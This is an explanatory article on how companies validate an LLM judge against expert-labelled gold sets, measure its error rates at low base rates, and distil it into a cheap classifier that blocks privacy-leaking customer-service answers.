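# How an LLM judge is validated, promoted and distilled into a cheap classifier that controls an oversight gate

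## What the stages are and why systems move through them

Companies that run AI systems on live traffic usually check the output, so that answers which break a rule do not reach the customer. Who or what does the checking tends to change as traffic grows. People do it first, because somebody has to decide what the rule means in hard cases. Then a large language model does most of the checking, using written criteria. Later, a much smaller model trained to copy the large model's verdicts does the same job for around a hundredth of the price. Each change makes the check cheaper but less directly based on human judgment. The full sequence has no settled name. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar cycle on online platforms the "Abuse Detection Lifecycle", and hamel.dev's practitioner's guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*,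 calls the early steps "Critique Shadowing".

Suppose a company's customer-service assistant answers 1,000,000 messages a day, and 1,000 of the answers reveal private data, such as another customer's address or order history. The company's software holds each answer briefly before sending it and can block it.

An evaluator is anything that labels or scores those answers, whether a person, a language model, a small classifier or a rule that looks for card numbers. An LLM judge ("the judge") is a large language model prompted with written criteria. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), meaning that the model P generates an evaluation E from the item x combined with a context C. Here x is the assistant's answer, C holds the privacy policy and the instructions, and E is "block" or "allow". The same set-up can produce a score from 1 to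 5 or a choice between two answers, but somebody then has to turn the score into a decision.

A gate is a point where a verdict decides whether an answer is released, blocked or sent to a reviewer. An evaluator owns the gate when its verdict takes effect without another evaluator checking the case. If a human reviews every answer a judge flags but nobody reviews the rest, the judge owns the decision to release but not the decision to block.

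### Verdicts against truth

Say an evaluator catches 900 of the day's 1,000 leaks and also flags 999 answers that were fine.

| | Reveals private data | Acceptable | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true violations that the evaluator flags (900 of 1,000, or 90%). Specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it leaves unflagged (998,001 of 999,000, or 99.9%). The remaining 0.1% is the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flags that are right (900 of 1,899, or 47%). The base rate is the share of all traffic that breaks the policy, here 0.1%.

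Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single column, so they do not depend directly on how common leaks are. Precision is calculated from a row that mixes the two columns, so it falls as leaks get rarer. Overall accuracy is close to useless at this base rate, because a rule that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time, slightly more often than the evaluator above, which is right 99.89% of the time.

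*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to Pinterest, where the team estimates how much of what users see breaks the rules. At a base rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. The team therefore tunes its judge's prompt to keep false positives low while holding sensitivity above a minimum.

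Test sets with a balanced mix of cases hide this effect. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on 1,500 social-media videos, 823 of which carried a risk that advertisers might want to avoid. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, one of the two best, reached a precision of 0.87 and a sensitivity of 0.95. With that mix of videos, even these scores imply that the model flagged roughly one safe video in six. An evaluator with the same error rates would flag about 170,000 acceptable customer-service answers a day to catch 950 leaks. Current models are much better than the ones tested, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

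### The five stages

Published prices give a sense of scale. Levi and colleagues put the cost of professional human review at $974 for their 1,500 videos, of which reviewers watched at most a minute each, or about 65 cents a video. At PayPal, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Our Own Jev*, measured a large judge and its small replacement on the same kind of work, sorting records of coding sessions for use as training data. The large judge cost about $6.30 per 1,000 records and took 1.77 seconds for each. The small one costs about $0.06 per 1,000 and takes under a fifth of a second. Both read a short summary of the session, not the whole transcript, so the load is not far from that of checking a chat answer. Scaled up to a million items, the stages look like this:

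| Stage | Whose verdict takes effect | Rough cost | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | A person's | $650,000 per million | Up to a minute or so |
| Judge as adviser | A person's, with the judge's verdict to hand | $6,300 per million, plus the people | About 2 seconds, plus the person's time |
| Validated judge with authority | The judge's | $6,300 per million | About 2 seconds |
| Judge as labeller of training data | The judge's, until the classifier takes over | $1,300 once, for 200,000 labels | Irrelevant, since no customer is waiting |
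| Distilled classifier at the gate | The classifier's | $60 per million | Under 0.2 seconds |

The human figure is too high for the running example, because reading a chat answer takes less time than watching a video. But even at ten seconds an answer, the company would need about 350 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Companies don't hire that many people for such a check, so human labelling covers only a sample.

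What should change hands along with the work is evidence, and the kind of evidence differs from step to step.

Before a judge advises anyone, people have to write down the policy, label a set of cases under it (the gold set), and agree with one another often enough for the labels to be reliable. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. hamel.dev recommends having one domain expert mark each case pass or fail and write down why, starting with about 30 examples and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. This works well for finding out what the policy means, but people also have to search for rare violations such as leaks, because 30 answers drawn at random from the company's traffic would contain no leak 97% of the time.

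A judge in the advisory stage saves little money, because people still decide every case they would have decided before. The company does get a record of where the judge's verdicts differ from the reviewers'. It can build the same record without showing reviewers the judge's verdicts by running the judge in shadow mode, in which the software logs the verdicts on live traffic but does not act on them.

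Before giving the judge authority, the company should measure how well it agrees with experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to build and test such a judge, which was tried on AI answers about the news. Senior experts set the standards, a largely separate pool of experts labels a gold set, and engineers then refine the judge until it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving. On the neutrality of answers, the experts scored 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. The judge reached an F1 of 0.86 against their consensus (F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number). These two figures are on different scales, so they aren't enough to show whether the judge agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other.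 A judge that merely stopped improving may still be well short of that level, which is a reason to keep it as an adviser. For the privacy gate, the company would also want to measure sensitivity and specificity separately, on cases that nobody used to tune the prompt.

Once the judge controls the gate, people spend their time on the policy, appeals and audits. The company can also use the judge's cheap labels to train a classifier. Before doing so, it should know which mistakes the judge makes, not only how many, because a classifier trained on those labels learns the same mistakes.

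*Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) applies most of this sequence to a problem close to the running example. The researchers started from an earlier study in which 677 people rated how private 250 texts were, on a scale from 1 to 5. A judge with 675 billion parameters then rated about 200,000 other texts, and the researchers trained a classifier with 150 million parameters on its ratings. Training a small model to reproduce the labels or scores of a larger one is called distillation. The classifier's agreement with the average human rating, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.737, and the judge's was 0.716. They suspect the classifier scored higher because training on so many labels smooths out some of the judge's noise, not because it understands privacy better.

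This result is encouraging, and it includes a comparison with people, which matters most before a classifier takes over a gate. Weng and colleagues compare their small judge only with the large judge. The two agree on 83 to 85% of cases for one question and 91 to 92.5% for another, but those figures don't measure how often either model is right. Still, 250 texts are too few to support a gate at a base rate of one in a thousand. Even if all 250 were acceptable and the classifier flagged none of them, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate would be about 1.2%. In the running example, a rate that high would mean some 12,000 wrongly blocked answers a day.

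### Why the work moves on

The most obvious reason to move from a large judge to a distilled classifier is cost. At PayPal's prices, the large judge would cost the company about $2.3 million a year and the distilled classifier about $22,000. The judging also has to be redone and paid for again whenever the rules change. Weng and colleagues estimated that one pass of the large judge over their 148,000 records would cost on the order of $1,000 and take about 73 hours. They found this acceptable for a single audit, but not for every new batch or every revision of the categories.

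Delay matters most at a gate, because the customer waits while the evaluator works. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that writes out its reasoning with one that returns only a label. The reasoning guard produced about 238 tokens (word fragments) per verdict and took about 10 seconds at the median, while the label-only guard took 68 milliseconds. The label-only guard was also more accurate on the assistant's responses, so a slower verdict is not necessarily a better one. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports on a production system that checks every request and every response, with a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. Its classifier outputs a single token, allow or block, and met the target at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second, taking 57 to 61 milliseconds. A million messages a day averages about 12 a second, which is within the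 tested loads.

An evaluator can block only the answers it checks. A team that reads 1,000 random answers a day will come across one leak on average, and a judge that checks a tenth of the traffic can stop at most about 100 of the 1,000 leaks. A sample and an expensive judge are enough to estimate how common violations are. Dobi and colleagues did this, and using a judge in place of human-only review cut their labelling time about fifteenfold and the cost more than tenfold. But a company that wants to stop leaks has to check every answer, which is why a distilled classifier is so attractive.

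Privacy is another reason to distill the judge into a model that runs locally. Checking text for private data with another firm's model means sending the private data to that firm. Loiseau and colleagues give this as a reason for distilling the judge, and PayPal ruled out a hosted service partly because its session records contain source code and internal addresses.

### A short history

Small classifiers came before LLM judges. In August 2022, OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* announced free access for its business customers to classifiers that detect sexual, hateful or violent text, among other things. Developers of such classifiers traditionally had people label thousands of examples.

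A year later, on 15 August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* gave an early public description of the loop that this sequence depends on. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small "golden set" of cases under it. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reads the guideline and labels the same cases without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguity in the wording and clarify the guideline. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the guideline. The company can then use GPT-4's predictions to train a much smaller model that handles large volumes. OpenAI said that the process cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. It also warned of biases from the model's training and wanted people to keep monitoring the results.

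The loop improves the policy more reliably than it tests the judge. Once experts have rewritten a guideline until GPT-4 agrees with them on the golden set, they can no longer use that set as an independent measure of GPT-4. Goldfarb and colleagues avoid part of this problem by settling the standards before refining the judge. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator?* reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 in 2023 did better than lightly trained moderators and worse than experienced ones.

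Other companies have since built the whole sequence. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn calibrated a judge of search results on a few hundred expert labels and distilled it into a model that costs 92 times less to run. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes distilled rules, rather than a classifier, that decide about 85% of cases.

OpenAI kept using a reasoning model as a judge even after it had smaller, faster classifiers. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), in areas such as biology and self-harm, high-sensitivity classifiers pick out the content that needs attention, and the reasoning model then reviews it against the written policy. In some product launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all the computing power. The practical reason for using that much is that the reasoning model needs only the new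 text when the policy changes, whereas a conventional classifier learns the rule from labelled examples, without seeing the policy, and has to be retrained. However, OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy.

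## Making the human labels that everything is measured against

The company in the running example will score both the judge and the later classifier against its gold set, so errors in the gold set distort every later measurement. Building the set starts with the policy and ends with reserving part of the set for testing, but the order is looser in practice because people keep discovering what the policy should say while they label.

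### Writing the policy

The rule "Block answers that reveal private data" leaves most of the hard questions open, such as whether a first name counts, or an order number that anyone can look up. Goldfarb and colleagues, who built the judge of AI answers about the news, worked through similar questions by interviewing senior practitioners and showing them real AI outputs. A small internal group turned the interviews into written standards, each with a rating scale and a space for the labeller's reasons, and revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently. The neutrality standard became a flowchart in which the labeller first decides what kind of request the user made and then applies the rules for that kind, so an answer that argues one side is acceptable if the user asked for one side. A privacy policy needs a similar branch, because an address can be shown to its owner but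 not to another customer.

The written standards seem to have mattered a good deal. The expert-guided judge reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 against the experts when identifying bad sources, while judges that two AI coding agents built from a minimal task description reached 0.03 and 0.30. Some of that gap is unsurprising because the agents had no access to the experts' definition of a bad source.

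Grading real outputs tends to change a policy, however carefully people write it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that generates automatic checks and keeps the ones that best match the user's grades. Most were checking a model that extracts the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. As participants graded, they added criteria for new kinds of failure and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Several participants realised that they needed to change earlier grades, and one gave bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, in order to stay consistent.

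Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Their study observed nine people in sessions of about an hour, so it can't show how long the drift lasts when experts work on their own product, but practitioners also report drift. A post on hamel.dev describes an expert at the software company Honeycomb who realised, on reading the judge's reasoning, that he had been treating certain edge cases inconsistently. Reinterpretation of existing criteria is the more worrying kind of drift for a privacy gate, because a reviewer who has read fifty answers containing partial addresses may start to think of them as normal.

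Later tools are designed for criteria that change. *EvalAssist* (2025) lets users test and rewrite their criteria on a few cases before applying them to a large dataset. *PromptOps* (2026) treats changing criteria as a maintenance problem after deployment, because an unchanged judge can come to agree less with the intended policy when the users, the rules or the mix of cases changes. Each label in a gold set should therefore include the version of the policy it was made under. When the wording changes, people relabel the affected cases or drop them. Cases that helped to shape the wording can go into the judge's prompt as examples, but not into the test set.

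### Finding enough violations

Reviewers would have to read about 100,000 random answers to collect 100 leaks, so the company has to search for leaks deliberately. Goldfarb and colleagues oversampled rare categories and combined real forum questions, expert-written questions that probed weak points, and synthetic questions that filled the gaps. hamel.dev suggests having a language model write the users' messages and feeding them to the real system, so that people label the system's own answers. The company could fill a test database with invented customers and ask about a name that matches several accounts. When a leak turns up, reviewers can search for others like it.

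A keyword rule or a draft judge can also pick out likely leaks from live traffic. But it finds only the leaks it can recognise, so a gold set made of those will make it look more accurate than it is. The set also needs answers drawn at random from the traffic that no evaluator flagged.

Whoever collects the cases has to record how they chose them. Suppose the company labels 500 of the 1,899 answers that the evaluator in the running example flagged in a day, and 500 of the 998,101 that it did not flag. Each labelled answer from the flagged group represents about four answers in the day's traffic, and each one from the unflagged group represents about 2,000. A single leak among the labelled unflagged answers would therefore suggest, very roughly, 2,000 missed leaks, more than twice as many as the evaluator caught. Without a record of the groups and their sizes, it would look like one case in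 a thousand. Synthetic cases don't represent any share of the traffic, so they can show whether a judge recognises a type of leak but not how often it occurs. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), on rewriting text to reduce demographic bias, uses a human-rated sample that over-represents certain kinds of case for error analysis, and does not estimate prevalence from it.

### Who labels, and what they see

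Practitioners disagree about how many experts to use. hamel.dev treats one as enough, while Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* accepts one as a start but warns that the judge will inherit that person's biases. A second expert exposes disagreements, and a third can break ties. Using labellers who mostly didn't write the rules, as Goldfarb and colleagues did, also tests the rules' wording better, because the people who wrote a rule already know what they meant.

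A company with only one expert can still check whether that person labels consistently. Chrome for Developers recommends having the expert relabel a random tenth of the cases a week later without seeing the first labels. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, an annotator who did not know which items were repeats gave exactly the same rating as before only 54.2% of the time, and came within one point 86.1% of the time.

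Labellers should work without seeing the judge's answers or one another's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the effect of a model's suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 labellers on subjective tasks. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and people adopted so many of them that the labels shifted towards the model's. Scoring the model against these labels, rather than labels from people who had worked unaided, raised its F1 by as much as 0.56 on some categories.

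Chrome for Developers nevertheless suggests saving time by having a language model write the first labels and experts correct them. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) offers a little evidence for this. Two annotators labelling emotions in text took about 50% longer without the model's answers, and their agreement fell only slightly, so the researchers went back to showing the answers. But they had tried the assisted method on just 40 fragments, and we would also expect agreement to fall slightly if the model's answers had been pushing both annotators toward the same labels. Correcting a model's labels may be a reasonable way to produce training data, but it is too risky for labels that will later be used to score the same model.

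### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people each label the same 200 messages from the company's assistant.

| | Second person flags | Second person clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person flags | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| First person clears | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. Some of that would happen by luck. Each person flags 20% of the messages, so if they did it at random they would both flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and both clear 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the two people achieved:

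κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

With only 200 messages, a rough 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.56 to 0.82. Kappa also depends on how common violations are in the sample, which makes it harder to compare across gold sets.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from chance, and it can handle more than two labellers, missing labels and ordered scales.

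Chrome for Developers asks for a kappa of at least 0.61 before work on the judge begins, and Goldfarb and colleagues aim for an alpha of at least 0.67. Both thresholds are conventions rather than values based on the consequences of a wrong verdict at a gate. In the example above, a kappa of 0.69 meets both thresholds, yet the two people agreed on only 30 of the 50 messages that at least one of them flagged.

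Each criterion needs its own figure. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a second labelling pass over 50 items in which kappa ranged from 0.51 for whether a response was the right length to 0.87 for whether it sounded natural. (The calculation gave partial credit for near misses on ordered scales, which may account for some of the spread.) The results from Goldfarb and colleagues vary too:

| Standard | Experts' alpha, tuning set | Experts' alpha, test set (95% interval) | Judge's F1, test set |
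|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source, six categories | 0.82 | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet, yes or no | 0.93 | 0.69 (0.52–0.83) | 0.97 |
| Neutrality, yes or no | 0.79 | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) | 0.86 |
| Political lean, three categories | 0.68 | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) | 0.79 |

Three of the four standards reach 0.67 on the test set, but only the standard for type of source has its whole interval above that value. The judge's target, an F1 above 0.70, is also fairly low, because an evaluator with precision and sensitivity both at 0.70 misses three violations in ten.

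### Human agreement as a ceiling

A judge's agreement with human labels means little without knowing how well people agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies how models respond when users disagree with them. On one criterion, the judge's kappa against an expert was 0.52, but two experts reached only 0.54 with each other. Most of the difficulty probably lies in the criterion, and a better judge would have little room to show that it was better.

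The two people in the worked example agreed on 90% of messages. If they make mistakes independently and at the same rate, each is wrong about 5% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with either of them about 95% of the time. A judge that agreed with one of them on every message would reproduce all of that person's mistakes. A judge can therefore score above the human agreement rate, but near or above that rate, a higher score is no longer good evidence of a better judge. Pooling several people's labels cancels some of the independent errors and so raises this threshold, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding that everyone shares.

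Goldfarb and colleagues report the experts' agreement and the judge's results on different scales, but the neutrality results can be roughly converted. Of the 159 test responses, 99 failed the neutrality test and were then analysed for political lean. If the judge failed a similar share of responses, its accuracy of about 86% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.70, close to the experts' alpha of 0.72. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because the judge was scored against labels that a senior expert had adjudicated. An individual expert would probably agree more with those labels than with another individual expert's.

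The ceiling becomes a problem sooner at a gate, because the tolerable error rates are small. If reviewers missed a leak in 1% of the answers they marked acceptable, which could easily happen in a gold set that is deliberately full of leaks, a perfect judge would appear to block 1% of acceptable answers. That is ten times the false-positive rate of the evaluator in the running example.

### Disputes, and cases with two defensible answers

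When two labellers disagree, Goldfarb and colleagues have a senior expert decide the case. They also check for repeated disagreement over the same standard, which often means that its definition is unclear. If experts differ for deeper reasons, a larger group considers the case and takes a majority vote if it can't agree. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) used a slower procedure, the Delphi method. Senior engineers assessed the same pieces of code in three rounds, and after each round they read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and could revise their own. Three rounds would be too much work for every disputed message, but they might suit the few cases used to settle what the policy means.

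Some disputes remain because the policy allows both answers. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that a neighbour's parcel is arriving on the same van. It gives no name or address, but it reveals that the neighbour ordered something. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters have to pick one answer in cases like this.

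Suppose 35% of reviewers choose "block" and 65% choose "allow". These labels could come from reviewers who are all certain. They could also come from a group in which 20% think only "block" is right, 50% think only "allow" is right, and 30% find both defensible and split evenly between them. If the company wants to block any answer that at least half of its reviewers could reasonably call a leak, it should release the answer in the first case and block it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the company cannot distinguish these cases, however many single-choice labels it collects, unless the instructions specify how reviewers should choose when they find both options defensible.

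When more than one answer seems acceptable, people and models choose between them differently, so a judge can match people's single choices well and still make decisions they wouldn't want. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, choosing a judge by its agreement with single-choice labels selected one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen by the researchers' own method. On toxicity, the usual measure ranked the best of eight models second to last. The human datasets contained only single choices, so these figures depend on an assumption about how often people would have accepted both answers. The researchers simulated this using the range of rates they had measured in the models. The mechanism is convincing, but a company won't know how much it matters for its own policy until it asks its reviewers when they would accept both answers.

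The simplest remedy is to give reviewers a "maybe" option and ask them to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Alternatively, reviewers can mark every answer they find defensible, and the company can compare the share of people who accept each answer with the share of the judge's repeated runs that accept it. This takes reviewers more effort, but a company that already has single-choice labels need not redo them all, because in the experiments 100 cases labelled both ways recovered most of the benefit. It is better for the owner of the policy to decide once what the gate does with a "maybe" than for each reviewer to settle it by habit. Goldfarb and colleagues reduce every case to a single label, but they acknowledge that this can lose meaningful ambiguity and plan to record the ambiguity in future.

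### Freezing the test set

The company should reserve part of the gold set for testing before anyone tunes the judge. Goldfarb and colleagues used about 230 labelled sources for tuning and kept about 150 for the test. Chrome for Developers suggests a final test of 15 to 20 fresh cases, which is only enough to catch a badly overfitted judge. Even if a judge got all 20 right, its true error rate could be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence bound).

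Frozen labels are also useful later, when scores on live traffic shift and nobody knows whether the assistant or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses old human ratings as a fixed reference to tell which one changed. In one of its tests, replacing the judge with a newer Gemini model raised average scores for the same answers by roughly 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Whether a judge may correct the labels

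Once the labelling rules are final, Goldfarb and colleagues let engineers adjust the judge to fit the experts' labels, but not redefine the labels to fit the judge. Other companies have different rules. Meta can add reference labels but can't change or remove existing ones, while LinkedIn's calibration can change both the judge and the meaning of the labels.

There is a good case for reopening human labels when a judge objects to them, because people make mistakes and a judge is a cheap way to find them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a review of 108 human annotations in which the reviewers didn't know who or what had made each one. They marked only 45.3% as correct, about the same share as for the models' annotations. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical answers, 389 of the 834 passages sent for adjudication were sent only because GPT-5 had objected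 to something the annotators had let through. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) found that a significant portion of two models' supposed errors were actually the annotators' mistakes, although most were the models' own.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) illustrates the danger. On two datasets of machine-written summaries, two language models agreed with each other but disagreed with the human label in about 9% of cases. Two people re-examined 141 of these cases, and the models' accuracy rose under the corrected labels. It could not have fallen, because the reviewers looked only at cases where both models had been marked wrong, so each label they changed turned two errors into two correct answers. The reviewers also tended to call a summary hallucinated at any sign of inconsistency, which helps a strict judge more than a lenient one.

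Suppose a judge agrees with 940 of 1,000 gold labels. Reviewers re-examine the 60 disagreements, find that 20 of the labels were wrong, and correct them. The judge's accuracy appears to rise from 94% to 96%. If the reviewers also check 100 of the 940 agreements and find two wrong labels, that suggests the judge and the labellers made the same error on about 19 of the 940. Counting those errors against the judge brings its accuracy back to about 94%, so the apparent improvement came almost entirely from checking only the disagreements.

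*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows a safer way to recheck labels. People re-examined the cases that at least one of two judges had got wrong, mixed with a control sample that both had got right. The reviewers could not see the original labels, and a human made every final decision. The paper reports the corrected scores alongside the original ones as a sensitivity analysis.

For the frozen test set, the one-way rule from Goldfarb and colleagues is the better default, because a company that wants its judge approved has an incentive to dispute labels that count against the judge. The company can't apply the rule blindly to a privacy gate, though, because at very low error rates many of the judge's apparent false alarms may be leaks that the reviewers missed. It can send those cases for blind review along with a control sample, report the judge's score under both the old and the corrected labels,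 and put the corrections into the next dated version of the gold set. If the review shows that the policy was unclear, the policy's owner should clarify the wording, and people should then relabel every similar case, including those where the judge agreed with the original label.

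## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

Once the company has frozen its test set, it can run the judge on those cases and count the mistakes. It is harder to work out what the counts imply for live traffic, where leaks are far rarer than in the gold set, and how far to trust counts based on a hundred or so violations.

### Why one agreement figure is not enough

Suppose the judge catches 90% of leaks and clears 99% of acceptable answers. (The evaluator in the first section cleared 99.9%.) The table shows how the same judge would perform on a gold set in which half the cases are leaks and on a day of live traffic.

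| | Gold set, half leaks | Live traffic, 0.1% leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |

On live traffic the judge raises 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Kappa falls because chance would now produce nearly all the agreement. Two labellers who flagged at random, one at the true leak rate and one at the judge's flag rate, would agree on 98.8% of answers, and the judge is correct on 99.0%. A manager who approved the judge because of its kappa of 0.89 would find that about eleven of every twelve answers it blocked were fine.

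*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing between judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and does not change with the base rate. The paper's reason is that when a judge is used to compare two AI assistants, the gap it measures between their violation rates is J times the true gap, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of the difference. In one of the paper's examples, a gold set of 1,000 cases contains 83 violations. Judge A catches 63 of them and wrongly flags 133 acceptable cases, while Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but Judge A has the higher J, at 0.61 compared with 0.49.

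J weights sensitivity and specificity equally, which makes sense for comparing assistants but not for running a gate. On the company's traffic, Judge A would stop about 190 more leaks a day than Judge B but wrongly block about 70,000 more answers, or roughly 360 for each extra leak stopped. That might be worthwhile to protect a home address but absurd to protect a first name, so the company has to weigh the two error rates itself.

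A judge that agrees with people on a share r of cases can still misstate the violation rate by as much as 1 − r, as *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) showed. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used two judges to score compressed language models on financial questions. The judges agreed with a human labeller on 91.4% and 90.0% of verdicts, but when they disagreed with the human, the DeepSeek judge tended to reject answers and the Claude judge tended to accept them. Switching from DeepSeek to Claude raised the models' scores by 4 to 15 points. The study's main comparisons still held because each judge scored every model in the same way. That consistency doesn't protect a gate, where each wrong verdict affects a customer.

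### How precise the error rates are

The sensitivity of 0.90 is an estimate. If the judge caught 90 of 100 gold leaks, the 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94, or from 175 down to 55 missed leaks a day. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a judge that misses 3% of leaks would still catch all 100 about one time in twenty. A clean result on 100 leaks therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on the miss rate after a clean result is 3 divided by the number of violations tested.

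Acceptable cases add nothing to this estimate, so a large gold set can be much less informative than a small one:

| Gold set | Leaks in it | Leaks caught | 95% interval for sensitivity | Leaks missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random answers | 10 | 9 | 0.60–0.98 | 20–400 |
| 200 answers, half leaks | 100 | 90 | 0.83–0.94 | 55–175 |
| 800 answers, half leaks | 400 | 360 | 0.87–0.93 | 75–135 |

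The random set needs fifty times as much labelling as the set of 200 but produces a much wider interval. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many leaks, so the searching and synthetic cases described in the previous section are worth the effort.

Specificity depends on the acceptable cases in the same way. If the judge wrongly flags 20 of 2,000 acceptable answers, its specificity is between about 0.985 and 0.994. At the company's volume, that means 6,500 to 15,400 wrongly blocked answers a day.

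These intervals account only for chance in which cases ended up in the gold set, not for mistakes in the gold labels or inconsistency in the judge's verdicts. In an experiment on ranking, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when run again at a setting that allows its output to vary. The intervals also depend on the leaks in the gold set resembling those in live traffic, which is doubtful because reviewers found some of the gold-set leaks with a keyword search and planted others in a test database.

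### Correcting the flag rate

The company will also want to know how many leaks its assistant produces, for instance to see whether a new version is safer. The judge flags 1.089% of answers, about eleven times the true leak rate, so its flag rate is a poor estimate. But if the company knows the judge's error rates, it can use them to estimate the true leak rate from the flag rate.

Let θ be the true leak rate and p the judge's flag rate. Every flag is either a caught leak or a false alarm, so

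p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ

and therefore

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the gold set and the traffic sample. With the running example's figures, the correction gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate.

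The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in specificity changes the estimate a lot. If the true specificity is 0.9895 instead of 0.99, the same flag rate implies a leak rate of 0.00044, less than half as high. At a specificity of 0.989, the estimated leak rate is negative. A gold set with 2,000 acceptable cases cannot distinguish these specificities, and its interval for specificity is compatible with any leak rate from zero to about 0.5%.

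The leak rate estimate is therefore limited mainly by the number of labelled acceptable cases. Lee and colleagues show how to divide a labelling budget between acceptable cases and leaks. In the running example, minimising their variance formula would take roughly 330 acceptable cases for every leak. Measuring the gate's sensitivity well requires almost the opposite mix, so a company that wants both numbers will probably need two gold sets.

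Averaging the human labels may also give a better estimate than using the judge. Lee and colleagues compare two ways of using the same number of human labels. One measures the judge's error rates and uses them to correct its flag rate, and the other averages the labels. They assume that the judge can label unlimited traffic for free. If the judge is equally accurate on cases that should be flagged and cases that shouldn't, and that accuracy is below about 85%, correction gives a worse estimate than averaging at every true rate. At 95% accuracy, correction is better only for true rates between about 6% and 94%, and a leak rate of 0.1% is far below that range. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough for correction to beat averaging, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges.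 On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, correction did beat averaging with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

The correction can be used with a gold set full of leaks because it remains valid when the gold set and live traffic have different base rates, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

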